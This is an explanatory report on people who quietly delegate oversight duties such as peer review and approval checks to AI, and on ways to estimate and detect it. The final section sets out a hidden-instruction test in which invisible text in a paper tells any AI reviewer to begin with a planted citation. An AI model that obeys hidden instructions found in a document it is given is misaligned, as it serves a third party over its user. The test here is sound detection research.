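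The best evidence from high-stakes work comes from *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators reported shadow AI, and one estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people used it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, summarise them and look things up. One interviewee admitted using shadow AI to prepare a technical report. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents or any use in safety-critical systems.

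Executives may not know how much shadow AI their staff use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much unapproved technology their companies use. The interviews also covered shadow AI in general, so they cannot show how many of these staff gave AI a check that a rule had assigned to them.

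The interviews support the prediction about private access. The one operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Elsewhere, interviewees said the tools were on everyone's phone, and several warned that blocking them would only move their use to personal devices, where the organisation could not see it. This might also have happened at the operator that reported no shadow AI.

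In the survey, 67% of employees whose organisation had banned generative AI had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, compared with 33% of those whose organisation had no policy. Bans might drive employees to public tools, or organisations might impose bans because their staff are already uploading such material.

Shadow AI often continued after the operators introduced approved tools, because people were already in the habit of using it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found that managers justified tolerating it by pointing to the lack of visible harm. This fits the prediction that unpunished delegation spreads, and it resembles what Vaughan described at NASA. However, nobody traced the habit from one person to the next.

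### What people do when they need not hide it

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives unusually detailed figures on how users treated these requests:

- They approved 97% of permission prompts, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.
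- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules would admit almost any command.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts.
- At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

The figures show how people treat a long series of small checks when avoiding them takes a few keystrokes and carries no stigma. However, these users were not hiding anything, since the product offers the settings to everyone, and bypassing the prompts is closer to open rubber-stamping than to delegation.

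The contrast between prompts and plans fits the prediction about rare errors, since people seem to look harder at things they often have reason to reject. But the contrast could also arise because plans interrupt less often than prompts, or because users have their own preferences about what the agent should build. Attentive people could also have approved 97% of the commands, since most were probably safe. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is stronger evidence of inattention, because testers approved most of them.

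Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. That change is open delegation, but an employer that relies on approval prompts as a safeguard may not know that its developers have turned them off. It can find out by reading their settings files.

### A model of the choice to delegate

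Huang and colleagues model a worker who has no psychological biases and weighs effort against results. The worker chooses how often to give a task to the AI and how much effort to put into verifying its output. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

Two abilities determine what the worker does. Execution efficiency is how little effort they need to do the task themselves. Verification ability is how well they find the AI's errors for a given amount of effort. In the default example, both run from 0 to 1.

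Take a worker with an execution efficiency of 0.5. In the default example:

- Doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 units of effort, and using the AI costs nothing.
- The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%.
- Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure (a benefit of 8 and an avoided loss of 6).

If the worker delegates without verifying, they save 2.5 in effort but lose 14 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 1.4 because the AI fails more often. The net gain is 1.1, so they delegate.

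Next, they decide whether verification is worth the trouble. The AI's work contains an error 35% of the time. Finding one lets the worker redo the task, which is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. In the example, a small amount of effort finds errors at a rate of twice the worker's verification ability, and each unit of effort costs 1. Verification therefore pays only if

2 × verification ability × 0.35 × 8 > 1

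which means that verification ability must exceed about 0.18. Below that level, the worker passes on whatever the AI produces.

Now suppose a better AI succeeds 95% of the time. Only 5% of tasks then have an error to find, so the 0.35 becomes 0.05 and the threshold rises to 1.25. Ability can't exceed 1, so no worker with this execution efficiency verifies anything. That isn't necessarily bad for the employer, because the AI now succeeds more often than the worker would. But nobody looks for the remaining errors, so they go through.

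A smaller improvement in the AI can do more damage. If its success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.70, some efficient workers who are poor at verification stop doing the task themselves, even though they are still more accurate than the AI. Huang and colleagues also find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate more, and that a tight time limit can rule out manual work or careful verification.

In the model, the gain from delegating is the same for every task, so a worker delegates either every task or none. In the default example, the switch comes at an execution efficiency of 0.72. If two workers are both poor at verification, one with an efficiency of 0.73 does everything by hand, while one with 0.71 delegates everything. A small change in workload or in the quality of the AI could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour.

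This is the least secure of the eight predictions. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes smoother. Vaughan's account of gradually shifting standards also suggests a smoother change. The model has not been properly tested. Its creators used data from one clinician's chest X-ray readings to show how to estimate its quantities, and they say this does not validate its causal claims.

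### When the delegated task is itself a check

The model was built for work such as diagnosis, where the safeguard against the AI's mistakes is a human checking its work. In undisclosed delegation, the overseer hands that checking to AI, which changes the calculation in several ways.

An AI can look like a very reliable checker when it is not. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 5% of items are wrong, a careful human checker misses 20% of the errors, and an AI misses 90% of them. If neither raises false alarms, the human gives the right verdict on 99% of items and the AI on 95.5%. The AI's score is this high because 95% of the items contain no error to miss.

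If we put these numbers into the default example and keep the other values the same, an overseer who delegates loses only 14 × 0.035 = 0.49 from worse results and still saves 2.5 in effort. The threshold for verification is about 1.3, so nobody verifies. An AI that misses nine errors in ten therefore discourages verification about as much as the excellent AI did. An overseer who is poor at verification would go back to checking by hand only if about a quarter of the items were wrong. This calculation extends the model and is not one of its reported results, but it gives a reason to expect more delegation where errors are rare.

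Verification also stops saving effort when the delegated job is oversight. A worker can often judge a finished draft faster than they could write it, but an overseer has to read a contract to discover that an AI has missed an error in it, and reading the contract is the job they were trying to avoid. In the default example, full verification takes 1 unit of effort and manual work takes 2.5. If both take 2.5, the threshold is two and a half times as high.

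Failure may also matter less to the overseer. The stake of 14 units assumes that the overseer always bears the consequences of failing. If only half of failures are discovered, the stake falls to 7 and the original threshold of 0.18 rises to 0.52, which illustrates the prediction about weak feedback.

Finally, the employer in the model cares about outcomes and costs and does not forbid delegation. But when a rule reserves the check for a person, delegating it breaks the rule even if the verdict is right. A penalty could deter the overseer from delegating, but it might have to be severe. In the illustration with 5% errors, the overseer gains about 2 units from each delegated check. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20 units, more than three times what the worker loses by failing at a task.

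### A scoring sheet for comparing posts

The first six questions on the sheet below are based on the predictions about where delegation happens, and the seventh is about concealment. Each answer scores 0 for no, 1 for partly or unknown, and 2 for yes. The sheet is an aid to judgement that nobody has validated, and the equal weights are arbitrary.

The two posts are invented. In the first, a contractor works from home, rating 120 chatbot answers a day for safety and writing a two-sentence reason for each. An honest rating takes six minutes, so the daily quota would take 12 hours. In the second, a nurse confirms a colleague's settings on an infusion pump, at the bedside, before a high-risk drug starts to flow.

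| Question | Safety rater | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Does honest checking take more time than the overseer has? | 2 | 1 |
| Are errors rare? | 1 | 2 |
| Could an AI produce the required output with less effort? | 2 | 0 |
| Do missed errors usually go unnoticed? | 2 | 1 |
| Can the overseer use AI without anyone seeing? | 2 | 0 |
| Have colleagues delegated without consequences? | 1 | 0 |
| **Total out of 12** | **10** | **4** |
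| Would admitting it cost the overseer pay, work or standing? (not in the total) | 2 | 2 |

The total excludes the question about admission because it predicts whether an overseer will hide delegation, not whether they will delegate. Both posts score 2 on it, so a manager should not expect either overseer to volunteer that they have handed work to AI.

A score of zero for whether an AI would save effort should carry more weight than it does in the total. The nurse could photograph the pump and ask a chatbot about it, but looking at the pump is quicker. If no AI would make the work easier, the person has little reason to delegate it, however tired or hurried they are.

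A person in a post with a low total may still skip the check. Koppel and colleagues found that some second nurses confirmed high-risk drugs without looking, long before chatbots were available. The nurse's post therefore needs a test for rubber-stamping, while the rater's post needs a test for both rubber-stamping and delegation to AI.

An organisation could test the sheet by scoring its posts, then investigating some with low scores as well as some with high ones.

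## How to estimate how common it is

A scoring sheet can rank posts, but a manager can't use it to work out whether 2% or 40% of the checks in a post go to an AI. An organisation can estimate that rate without identifying who is responsible. If overseers write their checks down, it can analyse all the text together, a method called corpus estimation. It can also run an anonymous survey, or use randomised response, in which a coin toss hides what any one person has admitted.

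### Estimating the share of AI text

Suppose that the word "commendable" appears in 1% of reviews written by people and 11% of reviews written by AI, and that it appears in 3% of this year's reviews. If people had written all of them, the figure would be 1%. Every ten percentage points of AI-written reviews add one point to it, so AI wrote about 20%:

AI share = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate) = (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%

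The word is not enough evidence to accuse any one reviewer of using AI. In this example, people wrote more than a quarter of the reviews that contain it, and 89% of the AI reviews do not contain it. But the estimate of the share of AI reviews in the whole set can still be good if the two reference rates are right.

Those rates can go out of date. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites research showing that people have become more likely to use words that LLMs favour. If the human rate for "commendable" has risen to 2%, the AI share falls to (3 − 2) / (11 − 2), or about 11%. If the human rate is still 1% but a newer model uses the word in only 6% of its reviews, the share rises to 40%.

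Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, made the first estimates of this kind for peer review. They used all the adjectives in a review, after removing technical terms, instead of a single word. For the human reference they took ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. For the AI reference they gave an LLM the conference's own reviewing instructions and had it review papers. They then treated the sentences in new reviews as a mixture:

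(1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

The method estimates α, the AI share, by finding the value that makes the observed adjectives most likely. When Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures they had made themselves, its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share.

| Conference | Field | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Machine learning | 1.6% | 10.6% |
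| NeurIPS 2023 | Machine learning | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL 2023 | Robotics | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP 2023 | Language processing | no data | 16.9% |

Estimates for reviews written before ChatGPT's release should be close to zero, so they indicate the method's error. Liang and colleagues found no significant rise in the estimates after the release for reviews at 15 journals in the Nature group.

These estimates are shares of sentences, so 10% could mean that AI wrote one review in ten or a tenth of every review. Light proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed the estimate, but when an LLM expanded a person's bullet points into a full review, the method counted the result as AI text. Liang and colleagues did not believe that many reviewers were having ChatGPT write whole reviews. The method also misses reviewers who get a verdict from a chatbot and write it up in their own words.

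The estimates are more useful for comparing groups. The AI share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, reviews whose writers reported low confidence, and reviews by people who replied less often to authors. The deadline result supports the prediction that overseers delegate more when they are short of time, although reviewers who submit close to the deadline may differ in other ways.

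### Where the 21% figure comes from

The best-known recent estimate is that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. It comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Emi works for Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detectors, and ran one of them, EditLens, on every review. EditLens sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, so the 15,899 are 21% of all reviews.

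The formula used for marker words can also correct a detector's count. In an invented example, a detector flags 1% of human reviews and 80% of AI reviews. If it flags 21% of all reviews, the corrected share of AI reviews is (21 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 25%.

False alarms on purely human text probably explain very little of Emi's figure. As a control, Emi ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it put none of them in the fully AI-generated category. The harder problem is telling an AI's review from a person's review that an AI has heavily rewritten. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared EditLens with a detector that works on a review's meaning, using the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers:

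| Category | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human, refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows how AI was actually used in these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. Both detectors found AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates for the category closest to delegation differ almost fivefold. We can therefore reasonably say that most ICLR 2026 reviews had some help from AI, but not that a fifth of the reviewers handed over their judgement.

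Emi argues that many did, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. If reviewers were using AI only for wording, the scores should be the same on average. But reviewers who use AI may be more lenient to begin with. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* avoids that problem with an experiment in which ICML's organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on LLMs or to limited use. In a sample of reviews, Pangram's software classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under limited use, yet the average scores for the same papers were almost identical. This is weak evidence against Emi's argument, because a difference of 13 percentage points in AI use is too small to rule out an effect of up to about half a point on the six-point scale.

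Even a perfect detector can't show whether a reviewer disclosed using AI. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, and Emi's count does not separate those who did from those who didn't. Detectors with only two categories can also miss AI text that people have edited substantially. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used one and concluded that it probably underestimates AI-assisted reviewing for this reason.

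### Crowd workers

Crowd workers are paid per task, which gives them a reason to let an AI do the work. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a detector on summaries written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries ChatGPT wrote, and recorded whether workers pasted text into the form. They estimated that workers had used an LLM for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

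The range is based on 46 summaries by 44 workers, though people often quote it without saying so. The lower figure counts summaries that the detector rated at least 98% likely to be AI-written, and the upper one counts those rated above 50%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The pasting records support the detector, since it classed all five summaries that workers typed without pasting as human-written.

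A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, appeared in final form in 2025 but used data from July 2023. On Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers, 161 workers did the same task, and three ways of counting gave estimates of 33% to 35%. The researchers then randomly divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task. Some workers saw a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, while others saw an indirect one asking them to use their own words. Some also faced an obstacle: the abstract appeared as an image, or the page blocked copying and pasting. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave these estimates of LLM use in the preprint:

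| Request | No obstacle | Text as an image | No copying or pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the detector's estimate by more than 40%, while the indirect request had no significant effect. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to seven points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The obstacles also work less well now, because current chatbots can read an image of a page.

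Prevention had side effects. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords in their summaries. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that somebody has used an LLM, which may make any remaining use harder to measure.

Xu and Malkin presented more recent experiments in 2026, using data from July and August 2025. They recruited 250 people, in five groups of about 50, for a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who admitted using an LLM, who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted in an answer to every open-ended question.

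- On Prolific, they flagged 8% of people who took the basic survey, and 2% of those who took a version twice as long.
- When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody.
- On Mechanical Turk, they flagged 83.7%.
- When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used an LLM. But 29.4% of answers were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question.

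The drop from 8% to zero is four people out of 50, which is not statistically significant. The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect the platform more than AI use, because 40.8% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of people working together or running several accounts. The 8% on Prolific does not show that LLM use has fallen since 2023, because giving an opinion on drones takes less effort than summarising a medical abstract, and looking for pasted text misses people who use an AI agent that types straight into the form.

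All of these studies measure help with writing, and neither summarising an abstract nor answering a survey is an oversight duty.

### Asking people anonymously

Researchers can use a survey to ask about judgement directly, which they can't do by analysing wording. In July 2026, after ICML's reviewing had ended, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* anonymously surveyed everyone who had taken part, except those already caught breaking the ban on LLM use. Of the 732 respondents who had reviewed under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM. Of the 425 who were allowed to use one for limited purposes, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use.

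The details are more informative about delegation. Among reviewers allowed limited use:

- 24.2% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases
- 16.2% had it draft an outline or parts of the review
- 14.8% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses

These groups overlap. A further 40.7% had an LLM check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention but many people would call judgement. But 83.7% of all reviewers who used LLMs said they read and verified the output very or extremely carefully, so many of them may be consulters rather than relayers. The survey also covered area chairs, who supervise the reviewers and recommend decisions. Nearly half of the 160 who answered had used an LLM for the job, though only six reported using it to identify strengths and weaknesses. The area chairs had received no specific rules about LLMs.

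Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Correcting for this only changed the result from 22.5% to 23.3%, but no correction can account for people who skipped the survey because of what they had done.

Respondents may also lie. In the follow-up study of crowd workers, 31 people left near-certain evidence of LLM use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 participants on Prolific admitted using an LLM, even though they were told their answer would not affect their pay. Yet 34% of Prolific participants in the earlier study cited by *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* said they used LLMs for open-ended questions. People may be more willing to admit that they use AI in general than that they used it in work for the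 person asking.

ICML is unusual because researchers measured LLM use there in several ways. Under the ban, the hidden-instruction test flagged about 1.5% of reviews, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using an LLM, and Pangram's software found signs of AI in about half of the reviews it checked. The gap between the last two figures is wider than it looks, because the survey counted anyone who had used an LLM even once, so the share of reviews affected should be lower than the share of reviewers.

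Part of the gap may come from the software picking up grammar tools that the ban allowed, and part is probably due to dishonesty or non-response. If ICML's reviewers had been as reluctant to confess as the 31 crowd workers, the true figure would be about 63%, but a crowd worker may fear losing pay, and an anonymous reviewer has less to lose. The evidence fits a rate of LLM use between a fifth and a half, and the rate of delegated judgement must be lower.

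### Letting a coin answer

Randomised response gives people a reason to be honest. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. They say "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth is, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 65% say yes when asked whether they have submitted an AI's judgement as their own in the past month. Heads accounts for 50 of those 65 percentage points, and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the rate is 15 / 50, or 30%.

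A "yes" is now much less incriminating. In this example, only 46% of the people who answer "yes" have delegated, and neither the researcher nor the respondents' managers can tell which ones.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents and a true rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points for a direct question and about 9 for the coin method, so the coin method needs more than four times as many people to be equally precise. For a team of 25, the coin method's margin is about 37 points, which is too wide to be useful.

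Respondents can also fail to follow the coin toss. An honest overseer who tosses heads may dislike saying "yes" to something they have not done. If one in ten of those who toss heads says "no" instead, the share of "yes" answers falls from 65% to 60% and the estimate from 30% to 20%. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends partly on how well researchers explain the method.

In the 1990s, Reckers and colleagues used randomised response to estimate how common premature sign-off was among auditors. Neither the ICML survey nor the crowd-work experiments used it, and no published study appears to have applied it to overseers who delegate to AI. A large organisation could do so cheaply and learn something new about how common this delegation is.

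### Posts that nobody has measured

The closest evidence on people paid to rate AI answers comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, which surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate the output of models, and 44 had noticed LLM-written answers in their data. The second figure doesn't measure how many workers used LLMs, because it could be the same whether 1% of them did or 50%. The most experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed, which suggests that others had missed it. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

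There seems to be no published estimate of how often code reviewers pass off an AI's review as their own. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code do not measure this, because those users skipped approval prompts openly.

There also appear to be no direct measurements of how often checks are delegated by people whom laws or professional rules appoint to do them, such as officials who review automated benefit decisions, auditors, and clinicians who sign off an AI's summary. The interviews at Australian infrastructure operators did not measure this either.

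The 21% from ICLR and the 33–46% from Mechanical Turk can't fill this gap, because officials work under different conditions. Peer reviewers are mostly unpaid, work unsupervised and have to write at length. Crowd workers earn more if they finish faster. An official usually has a salary, a work computer that the employer can monitor, and a career to lose. Those differences might make officials delegate less, or only hide it better.

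An organisation has to measure how common this is among its own overseers. If they write reasons for their decisions, it can compare recent reasons with those written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and with reasons an AI writes for the same kind of case. It should generate the AI reasons with the tools its staff are likely to use, because the estimate depends on them. If the overseers only approve or score, they leave no text to analyse, so the organisation has to ask them. It should ask about judgement, for example, "In how many of your last ten cases did you submit an AI's conclusion without first reaching your own?" Asking "Do you use AI?" would also count officials who only had a chatbot correct their punctuation.

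## How to detect AI-written reviews

A survey or a corpus estimate may show that AI wrote a fifth of an organisation's reviews, but not which ones. If overseers have to write something, two methods can identify individual AI-written reviews. An AI-text detector is software that estimates from wording alone whether an AI wrote a text. In a hidden-instruction test, the organiser adds an instruction to the document under review that a human reader does not see but an AI may obey, such as to use a particular phrase, then checks the review for that phrase. An organisation can run a detector on any review, even an old one, but it has to set up a hidden-instruction test before the review begins. The hidden-instruction test also misses more AI users, but it gives much better evidence against those it catches.

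### How detectors work

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The simplest detectors run a finished text through a language model and measure how predictable its words are. After "the experiments are", for example, "thorough" is more predictable than "lopsided", so it adds more to the AI score. But people can write predictably too, especially in a second language or to a fixed format, so these detectors can mistake their writing for an LLM's.

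Some open-source detectors try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in a text with others that a model might have put in the same places, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. The leading commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on large collections of examples to distinguish human from AI text. Pangram's developers pair human examples with very similar AI texts, which should stop the classifier from relying on subject matter.

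Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to decide what score counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests first choosing the highest false positive rate the organisation will tolerate, then setting the threshold to meet it.

A detector's threshold can matter more than its method. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors with their standard settings on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT. A detector that measures how predictable a text is flagged 99.8% of them as AI. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of detector on peer reviews, but first set the threshold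 so that it flagged none of a sample of human reviews. It then flagged practically no other human reviews, but in the harder of two tests it missed more than half of the AI ones. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, a manager who uses a free detector with its standard settings could accuse nearly every reviewer of using AI.

### What independent tests have found

Saha and colleagues built the most relevant test, with 50,156 peer reviews. They took human reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had LLMs write, expand or polish others for the same papers. These are the shares that five detectors labelled as AI-written in the harder test, which used newer models and more varied prompts:

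| Detector | AI wrote the review | AI expanded a person's main points | AI polished a person's review | Person wrote the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Log-likelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The human reviews were already public, so Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on them, which would make their measured false positive rates lower than their true rates. Two tests on other material suggest that the true rates are also low.

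*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's programme from before ChatGPT, when any flag had to be a false alarm. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of these applicants and Pangram 0.3%. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the rates per essay were lower. These figures count only texts labelled "AI", and for GPTZero only those labelled with high confidence. Including "mixed" labels and less confident results raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay about tenfold.

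For the other test, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram flagged two of them, or about one in 10,000, which matches the rate its developers report for human text.

Short texts are harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open one on 1,992 passages, such as news stories, restaurant reviews and résumés. Pangram made slightly more errors on short passages but still did well on fragments of under 50 words. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, were unsuitable for fragments that short. Many oversight duties call for only a sentence or two, so an organisation should not assume that a detector's published error rates apply to such short texts.

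Detectors have a reputation for misclassifying writing by non-native speakers of English, which was justified for early detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors that misclassified more than half of the essays from an English-language exam for foreign students, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin later reported that its detector performed significantly worse for non-native speakers only on texts under 300 words. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who had taken an English test.

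The bias therefore seems to depend on the detector. Park and colleagues tested 13 detectors, whose false positive rates on the non-native manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%. After a professional editor corrected the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The edited versions had the same authors and arguments as the originals, so these detectors were reacting to style.

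Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI. The detectors disagreed on 118, and 108 of these were articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. Requiring both detectors to flag a text would protect some innocent people but miss more AI-written text.

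A manager's suspicion is a poor way to detect AI-written reviews. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked the one classified as AI-written about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, so an unfounded suspicion can harm someone even if nobody makes an accusation.

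### How many flagged reviewers are innocent

Suppose that an organisation has 1,000 reviews, each by a different person, and that AI wrote 50 of them (5%). A detector catches 90% of AI reviews. The number of innocent people it flags depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | AI reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | about 10 | 17% |
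| 0.1% | 45 | about 1 | 2% |

The chance that a flagged reviewer is innocent depends on how common AI-written reviews are, and it can be much higher than the detector's false positive rate. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written reviews and 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 reviews, the detector would flag 45 of them and about 10 of the other 950, so about one in six flagged reviewers would be innocent. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the detector would flag nine guilty reviewers and about ten innocent ones. A flag is therefore weaker evidence in a team where delegation is rare, which is a good reason to estimate how common it is before accusing anyone.

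At a large conference, even a very low false positive rate can lead to many wrongful accusations. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have meant 75 wrongful accusations, and 3% would have meant 2,250.

An organisation can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own overseers by running the detector on reviews they wrote before ChatGPT's release. If the detector flags none of 300 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no flags.

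A second flag on the same person doesn't double the evidence against them. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) points out that somebody whose natural style resembles an LLM's will set off the detector repeatedly. The same doubt applies to multiple flags within a long document. NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers in 2026 after Pangram flagged a large share of the text in each, though the organisers also considered authors' declarations about AI. Saha and colleagues think that polishing alone is unlikely to produce so many flags if the errors in different passages are independent, but one author's style might cause errors throughout a paper.

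### Why a detector cannot tell polishing from delegation

Suppose one reviewer reads a paper, writes a blunt page of criticism and asks an LLM to smooth the prose. Another uploads the paper, asks the LLM for criticism and submits the answer. An LLM chose the words of both reviews, and a detector can analyze only those words, not the reviewers' notes, their prompts or whether they read the paper.

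Pangram labelled 74.7% of reviews polished with an LLM as human, 3.1% as AI and the rest as mixed. It would therefore miss most reviewers who broke a ban on all LLM use by polishing their reviews. If the rules allow polishing, Pangram would wrongly flag some honest reviewers, even if it never made a mistake on purely human text. For instance, if 400 of the 950 honest reviewers in the earlier example had polished their reviews, it would flag about 12 of them.

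Saha and colleagues also accepted every suggestion from the grammar tool Grammarly on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 11 as mixed and none as AI. They then used software to translate reviews into another language and back, to imitate reviewers who write in their first language, and Pangram labelled at least 1% as AI. They argue that current detectors cannot enforce a rule that permits only polishing.

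The "mixed" label does not solve the problem. In one part of the test, an LLM received a paper and a person's main points about it, and expanded those points to about four times their length. Pangram labelled 92.6% of these reviews as AI and only 5.8% as mixed. Neither label shows whether the LLM added objections of its own.

Polishing can also turn into delegation without the reviewer intending it. In one example, a reviewer praised a paper's results and asked a technical question. The prompt didn't tell the LLM to preserve the content, and the "polished" version recommended rejection and asked for more experiments. LLMs added material more often when they were given the paper or a generous word limit, and Pangram flagged more of the resulting reviews as AI.

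Comparing arguments instead of wording does not reliably identify individual AI-written reviews. Saha and colleagues generated 45 AI reviews of each paper and measured how closely a submitted review resembled them. AI reviews were more similar on average than human ones, but the two groups overlapped too much. Depending on the measure, the comparison flagged between 4% and 8% of polished reviews and between 2% and 4% of purely human ones. One likely reason for the overlap is that a careful person and an LLM will raise the same objection to a paper with an obvious flaw.

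A detector's result is hard to contest because the detector gives only a label and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage. In 2026, ICLR sensibly used detection tools as a first filter and passed suspicious reviews to senior people to examine.

### How the hidden-instruction test works

Rao and colleagues designed a test that does not depend on style at all. The version that worked best has five steps:

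1. The organiser makes a long list of invented citations, such as "Baker et al. (2018)". Combining 9,999 common surnames with 11 years gives 109,989 of them.
2. For each paper, the organiser picks one citation at random and records it.
3. The organiser hides an instruction in the paper's file, for example in white letters on a white page, telling any AI to begin its review with that citation.
4. A reviewer gives the file to an LLM and asks for a review. The LLM processes the hidden text along with everything else and usually obeys it.
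5. The organiser checks whether each review begins with the citation assigned to that paper.

An honest reviewer has not seen the instruction, and the random choice was made independently of them. Whatever they write in their opening line, the chance that it matches is at most 1 in 109,989, even if they write exactly like a chatbot. A detector has no such guarantee, because its error rate depends on how people write, which varies between people and over time.

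Across 10,000 reviews, the limit of 1 in 109,989 per review allows up to a 9% chance that the test wrongly flags at least one person. The usual statistical correction would require stronger evidence for each review than a list of this length can provide, so the test would never flag anyone.

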